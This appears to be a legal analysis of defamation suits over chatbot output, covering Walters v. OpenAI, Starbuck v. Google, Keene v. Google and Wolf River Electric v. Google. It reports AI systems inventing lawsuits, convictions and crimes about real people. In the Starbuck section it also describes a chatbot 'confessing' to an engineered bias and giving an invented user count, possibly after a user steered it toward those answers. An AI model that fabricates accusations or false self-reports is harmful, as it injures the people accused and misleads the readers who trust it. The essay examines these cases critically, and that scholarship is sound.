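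Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, so Walters had to prove actual malice. By his own account, his show reaches 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment. Walters objected that a person who is famous only in one field is a public figure only for controversies he has joined, and that there was no controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT made one up. OpenAI defined the controversy more broadly, as the advocacy of gun-rights groups and corruption within them. If courts accept definitions that broad, an activist will have to prove actual malice for almost any scandal a model makes up about him. The objection would not have changed the outcome, though, because Walters also lost under the negligence standard.

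He had no evidence of actual malice either. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the accusation before he sued. AEI quotes Cason's view that knowing mistakes are possible is not the same as knowing that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false.

Walters testified that he was not claiming any harm, and he had told friends with some delight about the suit's publicity. Cason thought the accusation concerned a matter of public interest, so presumed damages would have required proof of actual malice. Walters had argued that a message to a single reader was a private matter. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires. His lawyer thought asking would have been pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could hardly retract a finished chat.

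Goldman calls the suit terrible and thinks other courts can learn only a limited amount from it. The finding on meaning could be the most important one for Keller, but Cason did not need it to decide the case. The ruling came from a trial judge, so it does not bind other courts, though the Delaware judge in Starbuck's suit against Google has since had to consider it.

### Understanding an accusation and believing it

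Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it." But people don't try to verify things they recognise as fiction. The text said that a man Riehl knew had stolen from an organisation he helped to run. Riehl understood the accusation but doubted it, so he phoned Gottlieb to find out whether it was true.

The "actual facts" test has mostly protected jokes, hyperbole and fiction. In the best-known example, *Hustler* published a crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, and readers could see that it was, in AEI's words, "an offensive joke". The ChatGPT text, by contrast, looked like a summary of a court document. Cason seems to have used a test for whether words make a factual claim to decide whether a reader would trust the claim.

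OpenAI also argued from what Riehl himself believed. It cited a Georgia decision, *Sigmon v. Womack*, for the rule that a statement cannot be defamatory if the people who read it did not understand it as factual. This makes some sense as a rule about harm, because Walters could not lose his reputation with a friend who knew the story was false. The rule would not help a developer whose user believed the accusation.

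The evidence about Riehl's beliefs was also more mixed than the judgment suggests. Walters quotes Riehl's sworn testimony that he found the output "very convincing" and was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl asked his business partner for advice, and the partner agreed that the story could be true. Riehl said he did not know the story was false until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI relies on other parts of the testimony, in which Riehl said he recognised at once that ChatGPT was giving him the wrong information about the foundation's lawsuit.

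Both accounts may be right. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that Riehl suspected for a while that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. So he could have known that the summary was wrong about the attorney general's case and still wondered whether his friend was a thief. OpenAI answered that no reasonable user would have drawn that conclusion. But a judge considering summary judgment must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing it, so a jury should arguably have decided what Riehl believed. If an old friend who served on the foundation's board came to suspect Walters, a stranger might well have believed the story.

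Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that the court's version of the reasonable reader has "time for reflection". That seems fair, since nobody should judge a long article by its headline. Riehl, however, spent his ninety minutes searching the web and phoning a witness, which is closer to investigation than reflection. If courts expect that much of a reasonable reader, very few false accusations will count as defamatory, because a good investigator can disprove most of them.

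### Readers who know less than Riehl

Cason judged the output as an unusually well-informed reader. The table compares him with Keller's neighbour and with a stranger who searches Keller's name online and sees an AI-written summary above the results.

| | Riehl | Keller's neighbour | The stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General warnings** | At sign-up, in the terms of use and under the text box | The same, though she may have stopped noticing them | Perhaps a small label |
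| **Experience of invented answers** | Yes | None that she noticed | None |
| **Warning about this answer** | ChatGPT could not open the link, and its knowledge ended in 2021 | None | None |
| **Means of checking** | The real complaint, and a phone call to the supposed plaintiff | Court records, if she knows how to search them | Links beside the summary |
| **Knowledge of the person accused** | A friend for more than ten years | Lives next door | None |

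The neighbour asked an ordinary question and got an answer that looked normal. A developer could argue that her inexperience is irrelevant because the test is objective, and that any reasonable person now knows that chatbots make mistakes. However, Cason gave considerable weight to what Riehl personally knew. Tedone (2026) observes in *AI One Year On* that Cason did not set a "reasonable AI user" test, but that Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT mattered a great deal to the result. If a developer can rely on a sceptical reader's knowledge, courts should also take a trusting reader's inexperience into account.

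Keller's position improves further if the reader acts on the answer. Reason quotes the tort scholar John Goldberg's example of an employer who rejects a job applicant because an AI system invented something damaging about the applicant. Goldberg thinks a private person who could prove this would have a strong claim. The developer would also have difficulty arguing that nobody could take the output as fact when an employer had done so, although the court would still have to decide whether the employer was reasonable to believe it.

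When a clinic at New York University filed a brief in *Walters*, supporting neither side, Google and Bing already put AI-written text above many search results, and Google gave users no way to turn it off. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) point out in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* that this brings model output to people who never chose to use a chatbot. These people have no history of odd chatbot conversations that might make them suspicious, and they are used to finding facts in that part of the screen.

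In a pending Minnesota case, the solar company Wolf River Electric says that Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. According to the complaint, the summary cited sources that did not support the claim, and customers cancelled their contracts. Quinn Emanuel contrasts these readers with the "savvy journalist" in *Walters*. The company is seeking more than $100 million, and in January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts.

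Links to sources support one part of Cason's reasoning and weaken the other. They give a reader an easy way to check a claim, as Riehl's copy of the complaint did, but they also suggest that somebody has already checked it. A newspaper that invents a conviction and attributes it to court records can't escape liability by arguing that its readers could have visited the courthouse, and links should not protect Google either. Google's argument is stronger if the linked page is open beside the summary and plainly contradicts it.

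True details can mislead readers as much as false citations can. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 after Bing's AI summary merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The summary described the educator's work correctly and then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Readers who knew his work would have recognized the first part as accurate, giving them more reason to trust the rest. The court sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024, so the case may never produce a ruling on what a reasonable reader would have thought.

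### What can a warning do?

OpenAI warned users when they signed up, in its terms of use, and in a line under the text box that read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." OpenAI argued that courts must take cautionary language into account and cited decisions in which words such as "could" and "we believe" had kept a statement from being defamatory.

Walters replied that the defendants in those cases had offered opinions or predictions, or had advised caution. ChatGPT, he argued, had stated flatly that he was being sued for embezzlement. He compared OpenAI to the neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…." He also pointed out that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people do not consult research tools for fiction.

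The law on repeating rumours favours Walters. In *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh explains that a person who repeats a damaging rumour is liable even if he calls it a rumour and, according to the *Restatement*, even if he says he doesn't believe it. Courts have created a few narrow exceptions, such as for someone who passes on a rumour to protect a family member. Volokh reasons that nobody would need these exceptions if admitting doubt were already a defence. He adds that a newspaper could not protect itself by printing "Warning: We may sometimes publish inaccurate information" on its front page. OpenAI told the Georgia court that the result would be the same for a newspaper, but on Volokh's account a newspaper with a similar warning would lose on this point.

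When a gossip repeats a rumour, listeners learn that somebody has made the accusation, and they may suspect that it is partly true. A chatbot's accusation may have no source at all, so a reader who understands hallucination has less reason to suspect any truth in it. But this applies only to readers who realise that the chatbot may have invented the accusation. A disclaimer about "inaccurate information" suggests the occasional wrong date, and few people would guess from it that a chatbot can make up an entire lawsuit against someone.

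The terms of use can't settle the matter either. A user may agree not to sue over mistakes, but Keller agreed to nothing, and his neighbour cannot waive Keller's rights. Volokh accepts that a label might work if it described the output as fiction or parody. The companies don't use such a label because few people would rely on a product labelled as fiction. Musser and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-4 for its "greater accuracy".

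They treat a disclaimer as one part of the context and cite two decisions in which a disclaimer failed. A Georgia defendant had written that he was not saying the plaintiffs were responsible for an atrocious act, but the court held that this did not cancel the plain meaning of his accusation. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that adding "in my opinion" generally does not protect a factual accusation.

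A warning about a particular answer deserves more weight than a warning about all of them. ChatGPT first responded that it could not open the link, which gave Riehl reason to think that any summary of the linked document would be worthless. If he had somehow extracted a summary without ChatGPT reversing that warning, Cason's conclusion would be easy to defend. But ChatGPT then responded that it could read the document after all, and Musser and colleagues argue that this reversal could mislead a reasonable user. Riehl testified that he disbelieved the first statement because the later ones were so convincing.

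Lawyers disagree about how much the general disclaimers contributed to the result. Benesch, a law firm, reads the ruling as treating the disclaimer as effectively a complete defense. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) mentions both the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output. Quinn Emanuel lists four facts, including that Riehl had a copy of the complaint, and describes the grounds as narrow. The difference matters because, as Goldman observes, suits of this kind are pointless if a standard disclaimer is enough to defeat them.

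AEI welcomes the decision because it encourages companies to warn users and to reduce errors. The ruling on negligence probably does encourage them to reduce errors, but the ruling on meaning could discourage this, since a small-print warning costs much less than a more accurate model.

Walters also argued that the warnings proved OpenAI knew it was spreading falsehoods, and quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth." OpenAI argued that the warnings proved it took care. Walters's argument fails for the reason Cason gave on actual malice. But if the warnings were too general to show that OpenAI doubted the accusation, they also seem too general to show a reader that the accusation was not meant as fact.

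### When the model is usually right

In the early days of ChatGPT, the law professor Orin Kerr suggested that "no one who tries ChatGPT could think its output is factually accurate". A 2023 study by William Walters and Esther Wilder, which Musser and colleagues cite, gives this some support. It found fabricated references in 55 percent of outputs from GPT-3.5, the family of models that Riehl was using. For GPT-4 the figure was already 18 percent, and models have improved a great deal since.

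The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk* quotes OpenAI's own warning, in its technical report on GPT-4, that hallucinations "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". People test a model on subjects they know, find that it is right, and then trust it on subjects they don't know.

If a chatbot is wrong in 40 of every 100 answers about people, a sensible reader would hesitate to think badly of Keller because of its answer. If it is wrong in only one of 100, the reader has good reason to believe it, even if she has read the warning and takes it seriously. She may still be overconfident, because models tend to be less accurate about private people like Keller than about famous ones, but she can't easily know that, so her mistake would be reasonable. Tedone similarly expects Cason's assumption about readers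 to become harder to sustain as people build AI into their everyday and professional decisions.

A developer that improves its model weakens its argument that nobody would believe the output, but gains better evidence that it took reasonable care. This seems sensible, because the developer would then have to defend its conduct instead of relying on its product's bad reputation.

The clinic offered fairly thin evidence on how far people trust chatbots. Musser and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Francesca Cabiddu and colleagues, which suggests that people trust a technology more as they come to depend on it in different situations. They also rely on a 2023 article in *Science* by Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane to argue that people may believe a model's output intuitively even when they know that some of it is false. This makes it plausible that warnings wear off, but it does not show a court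 what share of readers would believe a chatbot's accusation against a stranger. The clinic's figure of 200 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2024 does not show this either, since people can use a tool without trusting it.

Neither side's brief in *Walters* cited a survey of ordinary users, so Cason had little evidence beyond Riehl's testimony and the text of the warnings. American courts often hear survey evidence in trademark cases to help decide whether shoppers would confuse two brands. Keller's lawyers could run a similar survey. They could show the chatbot's answer to several hundred people, include the usual warning under the text box for half of them, and ask everyone whether they would lend Martin Keller money.

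## When does a company know that its model is defaming someone?

Survey evidence could help show that people believe a chatbot, but a public figure must also prove actual malice, which depends on what people at the company knew. Almost everyone who works on a language model knows that it sometimes invents things. If someone has complained, they may also know that it invents things about that person, or that it keeps repeating a particular falsehood. In *Walters*, Judge Cason held that knowing a model can make mistakes is not actual malice. An employee who knows that a particular accusation is false and chooses to keep publishing it plainly has actual malice. Most suits now before American courts fall between these two situations.

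### Is a known error rate enough?

Under *Sullivan* and *St. Amant*, actual malice concerns the particular statement the plaintiff is suing over. Any newspaper editor knows that tomorrow's edition will probably contain a mistake, and many papers regularly print corrections. If that general knowledge counted as actual malice, every honest mistake would qualify, and the rule would protect nobody.

The same reasoning helps chatbot companies. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Cason counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had gone to "great lengths to reduce hallucination" and had given extensive warnings. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists a broader defence argument, that hallucinations do not result from human choice at all, so nobody can be reckless about them. Although nobody chooses the wording of a particular answer, people do choose to launch a model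 with known faults and, after a complaint, whether to leave it as it is.

Libel law requires serious doubts about the statement, whereas the test for threats is conscious disregard of a substantial risk. A plaintiff could argue that a company consciously disregards such a risk when it measures its model's error rate and launches the model anyway. But someone who thinks a story is 97 percent likely to be true does not seriously doubt it, even though he knows it could be false.

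The reply becomes much stronger if the company has measured how many of its chatbot's accusations are false. Suppose testers ask a chatbot whether each of 1,000 private people has a criminal conviction. Twenty of them do, and the chatbot identifies all 20, but it also invents convictions for 30 of the other 980. Only 3 percent of its answers are wrong, yet 30 of its 50 accusations are false. Anyone who has seen these results knows that when the chatbot says a private person has a conviction, it is more likely to be wrong than right.

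A jury could reasonably find that such a person seriously doubted every accusation of this kind, even those that nobody at the company had read. *St. Amant* offers some support, because it lets jurors infer doubt when a publisher relies on an unverified anonymous phone call. An editor who printed every such call without reading it would not avoid liability by saying that he had no opinion about any one of them. No court seems to have decided a chatbot case on evidence like this, and a judge might still require proof that the person doubted the individual sentence. Most plaintiffs will start with only an overall error rate of a few percent, which should not be enough to support a finding of serious doubt.

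### What Starbuck told Google

Robby Starbuck, whose suit against Google was the source of the earlier lists of defamation elements, is a filmmaker and activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. Both sides agreed, for Google's motion to dismiss, that he is a public figure. He says he warned the company for almost two years. Adams took the following history from his complaint, which she had to accept as true at that stage.

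| Date | What Starbuck did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 13, 2023 | Posted on X that Google's chatbot, Bard, was making false statements about him, and tagged the company, its chief executive and a chief scientist | A Google employee contacted him the same day, and they corresponded by email |
| February 22, 2024 | Posted again, tagging a senior director in Google's AI divisions | The director followed his account. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned |
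| July 31 and August 12, 2025 | Sent two letters, which Google's legal department received | The first of the statements he is suing over appeared on August 14 |

The suit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly generated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They included claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had abused a fictitious ex-wife, and that he had falsely claimed military service. One said he had a 2001 assault conviction, and another said he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Four said he took part in the January 6 riot at the U.S. Capitol. Starbuck says that all of these claims and the sources cited for them were invented, and Google does not contend that any of the claims are true.

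Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says that the ruling could make Google liable for what Bard produced, including a false link to a white supremacist and arguments for Starbuck's execution. But those outputs date from 2023 and are not among the 22 statements in the suit, so they matter only as background to what Google knew. Google folded Bard into Gemini, its newer product, in February 2024, eighteen months before the first of those statements.

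According to the dates in the opinion, the complaints came before the statements. But a Google spokesperson told reporters that most of the allegations related to Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. The confusion helps Google, because if that account were right, the company could say that it had received a complaint and dealt with it.

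### Why the judge refused to dismiss the case

Google asked the court to throw out the suit before either side had gathered evidence. It argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication to anyone else, actual malice, or the damage that Tennessee law requires. It also pointed to its disclaimers. Google assumed, for the motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling does not establish that it can.

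On July 24, 2026, Adams denied the motion in full. She relied heavily on Delaware's rules for this stage of a lawsuit, under which the judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations, draws reasonable inferences in his favour, and lets the case continue if he could conceivably win. Federal courts are stricter and require a claim to be plausible, not merely possible. Google had argued that Starbuck needed to plead actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Adams answered that he must eventually prove malice to that standard, but that Delaware lets a plaintiff allege it in general terms.

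Her treatment of the two letters shows how low the standard is. She did not know what they said, because nobody had given the court copies. She wrote that it was enough that they could have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for policing the output, and that those people could have corrected it but did not. Google objected that Starbuck had written to lawyers, not engineers. Adams was not convinced that the legal department fell outside the group responsible for publication, because running an AI product is a team effort and hardly any precedents address how the "brought home" rule applies to one.

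Starbuck sent both letters before any of the 22 statements appeared, so the letters can have identified those accusations only if the products had made them earlier too. Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, will have to establish whether they had. It seems likely enough for the January 6 story, which kept recurring, but less likely for the shooting, which first appears in the list on October 17. Google's staff may therefore have known that the model was falsely accusing Starbuck of crimes without knowing that it would accuse him of the shooting.

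A company's knowledge that its model has repeatedly made false claims about someone may be evidence of actual malice. If an editor knows that a reporter has made up five crimes about the same man, and prints a sixth accusation without checking it, a jury could easily find that the editor doubted it. It would be odd if a company could defend itself by showing that its model never produced the same false claim twice. But a jury would still have to infer what particular employees believed, and they may have believed that an update had fixed the problem.

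Adams distinguished *Walters* partly because Walters had produced no evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the output would probably be false, whereas Starbuck alleges that he told Google beforehand. She also stressed that Cason had ruled after discovery and had expert testimony to consider. Starbuck could therefore lose later for much the same reasons as Walters.

Google argued that its warnings to users made malice implausible. Adams declined to consider the warnings because the complaint did not mention them, and she could not tell who had seen which one. She added that Google had cited no precedent on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood. A disclaimer seems unlikely to help a company that knew its statement was false.

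The ruling on damages was more ordinary. Tennessee does not presume that a false statement has harmed the plaintiff, but its courts accept emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck says he has received death threats and fears that someone who believes the accusations will attack his family. Starbuck had alleged enough under either state's law, so Adams did not have to choose between them.

### Can a chatbot give evidence against its maker?

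Two of Starbuck's most striking allegations come from the chatbot's own output. He says its responses to him included claims that Google had given it a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whom Google's executives disagree with politically, and that 2,843,917 different users had received false statements about him.

Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe that its AI routinely makes false statements about him, but to trust its statements on these two points. Google also suggested that he had manipulated the chatbot into the supposed confession. Adams replied that Google was asking her to infer that the AI's statements were never true, and that she could not draw inferences for the defendant at this stage. On the record before her, it was at least possible that the product tracked its users and had counted them correctly, and that it could examine its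 own programming and had accurately reported what it found.

Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, singles out this theory of proving actual malice and calls it "sensational", the word Adams also used. The label fits because, if the confession were accurate, Starbuck would have shown a deliberate attempt to hurt him, which is far worse than recklessness.

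There is very little reason to think that the model's account of why Google built it is accurate. An employee's testimony that her manager ordered a smear has value because she was in a position to hear the order. What a language model writes about its own design comes from its training data, any instructions it has received and the conversation so far, which would not normally include a record of what executives wanted. If Starbuck asked whether Google had built the model to harm conservatives, "yes" may simply have been the most likely continuation of the conversation. According to Google, he has not disclosed the prompts behind the 22 statements either.

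The chatbot's number is also unreliable. A true count would have to come from the company's records of its users' conversations, which a chatbot ordinarily cannot search, and someone would have had to decide which of millions of answers about Starbuck were false. The number's precision is not evidence of its accuracy, since ChatGPT also gave a case number for the lawsuit it invented against Walters.

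Volokh's Reason post, *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, calls the chatbot's supposed admissions "red herrings". Volokh does not think they are admissions by Google, or even evidence of the facts. That seems right for claims about executives' motives and audience size. Lawyers could easily test this by asking the chatbot the same questions about an activist who does not exist. If it also produced an admission of a plot against him, and gave a different seven-digit audience figure each time, no jury should rely on what it said about Starbuck on either subject.

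A model's account of itself could sometimes be useful. For example, a model can often quote its system instructions because they are part of the text it receives. But the instructions themselves would be much better evidence, and a plaintiff can demand them in discovery.

An output might also matter because of who read it. ABA Journal quotes a reply in which Gemini described its own "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information when prompted about Robby Starbuck." The model had no special authority to diagnose itself. But if Starbuck sent Google that reply with examples, the employees who read his letter had good reason to investigate. The reply would then help prove what they had been warned about, whether or not the diagnosis was correct.

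Adams relied on the user count more than on the confession. She called the count the "necessary link" between the 22 statements and people other than Starbuck who might have read them. Without it, Starbuck could point only to an allegation that his children and colleagues had seen the statements, and to two strangers. One was a woman whose mothers' group had found a Google AI "biography" that mentioned assault accusations, and the other had read that Starbuck took part in the riot. Starbuck has not named either stranger or said when in 2025 they saw the output. The date matters because anything they read before August would have come before the letters. His lawyer acknowledged that identifying the two could be a problem later.

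Google also argues that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the answers, according to a Mind Matters (2025) piece hostile to the company. That would defeat a claim based on those answers, since an answer that only Starbuck read would not count as publication. TechYes reports that Google's filing called this a "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations." Volokh thinks Starbuck has a possible claim only to the extent that readers might really have been deceived, rather than investigating hallucinations they already knew about.

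The ruling may encourage other plaintiffs to question a chatbot until it produces a confession, then put the transcript in a complaint. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes Delaware's pleading rules as "unusually permissive", so the tactic may work less well elsewhere. A federal judge could more easily dismiss the confession as implausible. But discovery is expensive, and a company might settle to avoid it even if the confession would never persuade a jury.

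### After a company has received a complaint

Volokh takes the complaints far more seriously than the confession. If Google's executives and lawyers knew that the statements were false and Google went on publishing them, he writes, that might be enough to show actual malice "on the part of Google the company", whatever one thinks about the AI. Nobody then has to decide whether a model can know anything. The approach works in stages:

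1. The model produces a false accusation. A public figure cannot recover for it, because nobody at the company knew.
2. The person accused tells the company what the model said and why it is false.
3. Somebody responsible for the output realises that the accusation is false, or seriously doubts it.
4. The company could prevent the accusation but leaves the model as it is, and the model repeats it to another user.

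The company is liable for what the model publishes at the fourth stage, not for the original mistake. In *Sullivan*, the commissioner demanded a retraction and the *Times* did not print one, but the Court did not treat this as adequate proof of actual malice. The newspaper had honestly wondered how the advertisement referred to him and had written to ask. A chatbot's case differs in an important way because the *Times* advertisement had already appeared when he complained. A chatbot can repeat the accusation after a complaint, so what the company's staff learned from the complaint bears on their state of mind when it does.

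A company does not automatically know that a statement is false because someone complains about it. People deny true accusations as well as false ones, so a reporter with a good source may keep believing her story after an angry phone call. A company whose chatbot has made up an accusation has less reason to keep believing it, because there is no reporter and no source. If the chatbot cited an article, an employee can discover in a few minutes that it does not exist.

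The clearest test of the approach so far is *Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he gathered evidence in prison against a suspected serial killer, a story told in the television series *Black Bird*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes Judge Thomas Durkin's account of the allegations. In May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, allegedly described Keene as serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The summaries linked to a Wikipedia page that contained neither claim. Keene complained three times, and he says that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI.

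On September 14, 2026, Durkin let the case continue over three of the four summaries. Google had relied on *Walters* to argue that nobody would take the summaries as fact. Durkin found the comparison unpersuasive, because someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants information and has not asked an AI model to write anything. Google also said a disclaimer accompanies every summary, but Keene's lawyer had run test searches in which no disclaimer appeared, and Durkin left that dispute for later.

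Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google failed to take reasonable steps over seventeen months and that this shows actual malice, which he must prove as a limited public figure. He has added four statements from 2026. The first, which appeared in an AI Overview dated June 15, was that he was "serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina," almost word for word a statement he had complained of a year earlier. Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it.

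If Keene can prove the apologies, he will have some evidence, which Starbuck may lack, that somebody at Google accepted that the statements were false. He would still have to connect that person with the people responsible for the summaries. Google could try to show that its engineers had made a correction and honestly believed that it had worked, but that defence would become harder to believe after the second and third complaints.

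The other additions are weaker. One summary called Keene a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and another listed a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene denies ever being a kingpin or having any involvement in weapons offences, but he did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy and receive ten years. No one at Google would have learned from a complaint about an invented murder sentence that these descriptions were wrong.

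### Objections to liability after notice

Companies would receive many complaints from people who want to hide the truth. A contractor with a real fraud conviction could write that the chatbot is lying about him, and the company might find it cheaper to suppress the answer than to check. His next customer would then lose information she had a right to read. Companies could reduce this danger by asking for evidence and searching public records before they act. The law does not require them to believe every complaint, because an employee who investigates and honestly concludes that the chatbot's accusation is true does not have actual malice. The hardest complaints concern real disputes, such as when a newspaper has published an accusation that its subject denies. A chatbot that accurately reports such an article is not hallucinating, and the company has much less reason to doubt what it says.

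Blocking a sentence doesn't stop a model from producing the same accusation in other words. If Keller complains about "Martin Keller has a conviction for fraud" and the developer blocks that sentence, the next user might still read that he "went to prison for swindling pensioners". An employee who knows that Keller has no conviction knows that both statements are false, so notice should cover the accusation and not just its wording. It should not automatically cover every other false claim the model might generate about him. A later claim that Keller beats his dog would raise the same question as the shooting in Starbuck's case, and the answer would depend on how often the model had generated false claims about Keller and whether anyone had noticed.

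The company may also be unable to stop the false accusation without blocking true statements. Developers can block a name altogether, but people share names. The aerospace educator Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because Bing's summary had added another man's terrorism conviction to his biography. That man, Jeffrey Battle, had been convicted, and a user researching terrorism cases had good reason to want that information. Microsoft would have learned from a complaint by the educator that Bing was confusing the two men, but not how to make Bing distinguish them reliably.

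Adams dealt with this point only briefly. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but she found no authority requiring him to do so in a complaint. The question would be harder to avoid at trial. A company that knows about a false accusation and tries in good faith to remove it behaves very differently from one that ignores the letter. But if its staff know the attempt has failed, they also know the model is still publishing a falsehood. The only safe course may then be to withdraw the answer or refuse questions about that person for a while.

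Notice is least useful once a developer has released a model for anyone to download. Starbuck's complaint covers Gemma, which Google describes as an open model distinct from the Gemini app, according to Particle News' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*. If a stranger runs a copy of Gemma on his own computer, a letter may give Google knowledge of the defamation, but Google cannot see what that copy writes or change it. Notice should go to whoever runs the copy, since they can filter its output or switch it off. The developer would still have to decide whether to fix the copies on its own servers and the next version.

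All of this depends on the victim finding out. Fortune reports that Starbuck learned in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was falsely placing him at the January 6 riot, because a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaign posted a screenshot. He sued Meta the following spring. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, so no court decided whether the company had known enough to be liable. When he sued Google that October, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Keller has no opponents who would post screenshots about him. His neighbour might stop inviting him to dinner, and he would never know there was anything to complain about.

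## When is a developer careless about false accusations?

If Keller did find out, he could win in most states by proving negligence, because he is a private person. He would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew. Nearly everyone is a private person in this sense, so most of the suits that developers could realistically lose will be about negligence.

Few such suits have reached the courts, and one reason may be that a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury. Keller might struggle to put a monetary value on a neighbour's coldness. Quinn Emanuel expects this limit to discourage some claims, but not those of plaintiffs who can prove business losses.

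### Wolf River Electric's lost customers

Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company suing Google, says it has such losses. Around September 2024, its employees found that people searching for the firm could read in an AI Overview that it was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar sellers in 2022 and solar lenders in 2024, but never Wolf River. The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) quotes several versions of the accusation. One dated the suit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third implied that Wolf River was among the companies involved in court judgments that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

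The first overview cited four web pages. According to the complaint, none of them reported a suit against Wolf River. Two of them, the attorney general's announcement and a news report about it, did not mention the firm. Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the firm's name.

Wolf River lists four customers, worth about $390,000 in business, who backed out between March 3 and March 11, 2025. One cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive assured him that the story was false. Sales staff had noticed cancellations since late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. A letter served with the complaint put the firm's losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, and by June 2025 the firm estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. To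 justify these figures, Wolf River would need evidence that the overviews drove away many more customers, and it would have to deduct what the cancelled work would have cost to carry out.

The letter has already helped Wolf River get its case sent back to state court. Google had moved the case to federal court, where many large companies prefer to defend themselves. A defendant has only 30 days to do so after learning that more than $75,000 is at stake. Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled on January 9, 2026 that Google had learned this from the letter in March 2025, almost three months before it moved the case, and he returned the case to Minnesota's courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff with tangible losses. As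 of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on whether Google was at fault.

Wolf River may still have to prove more than carelessness. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune Co.* (1985), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that private individuals need to prove only negligence, but that a company suing a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest in the area. Whether a company sells solar panels honestly could well be such a matter, so the parties may argue over whether Google counts as a media defendant. Perhaps for this reason, Wolf River accused Google in its original complaint of publishing the statements "knowingly, intentionally, and maliciously" and made no separate claim for negligence. Keller is an individual, so the actual malice requirement for companies would not apply to him.

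### Care before and after the sentence appears

When a reporter libels someone, the jury can ask what she did to check the story. Nobody at Google checked the sentence about Wolf River before customers read it, and nobody could have read every overview. If the failure to check were enough to make Google negligent, it would be liable for every error, a result Judge Cason rejected in *Walters*. A jury therefore has to look at how the company designed and tested the system, what warnings it gave, and how it corrected mistakes.

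In Wolf River's case, a program could have searched the four linked pages for the firm's name before showing the accusation, and it would have found that the name was missing from two of them. A more thorough program would compare the accusation itself with each page, since an article can mention a company without reporting that anyone has sued it. Checking takes time and computing power, and the program will make some mistakes. But it needs to run only when an answer accuses a named person or business of something, which excludes recipes, homework and most other uses of a chatbot.

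Volokh proposed precautions of this kind in 2023, as he recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. He suggested that a program should confirm that a quotation exists in its training data before attributing it to anyone. If that proved infeasible, developers could stop their models from using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals, because readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are real. Neither measure would have helped Wolf River, because the overviews about it paraphrased articles instead of inventing quotations.

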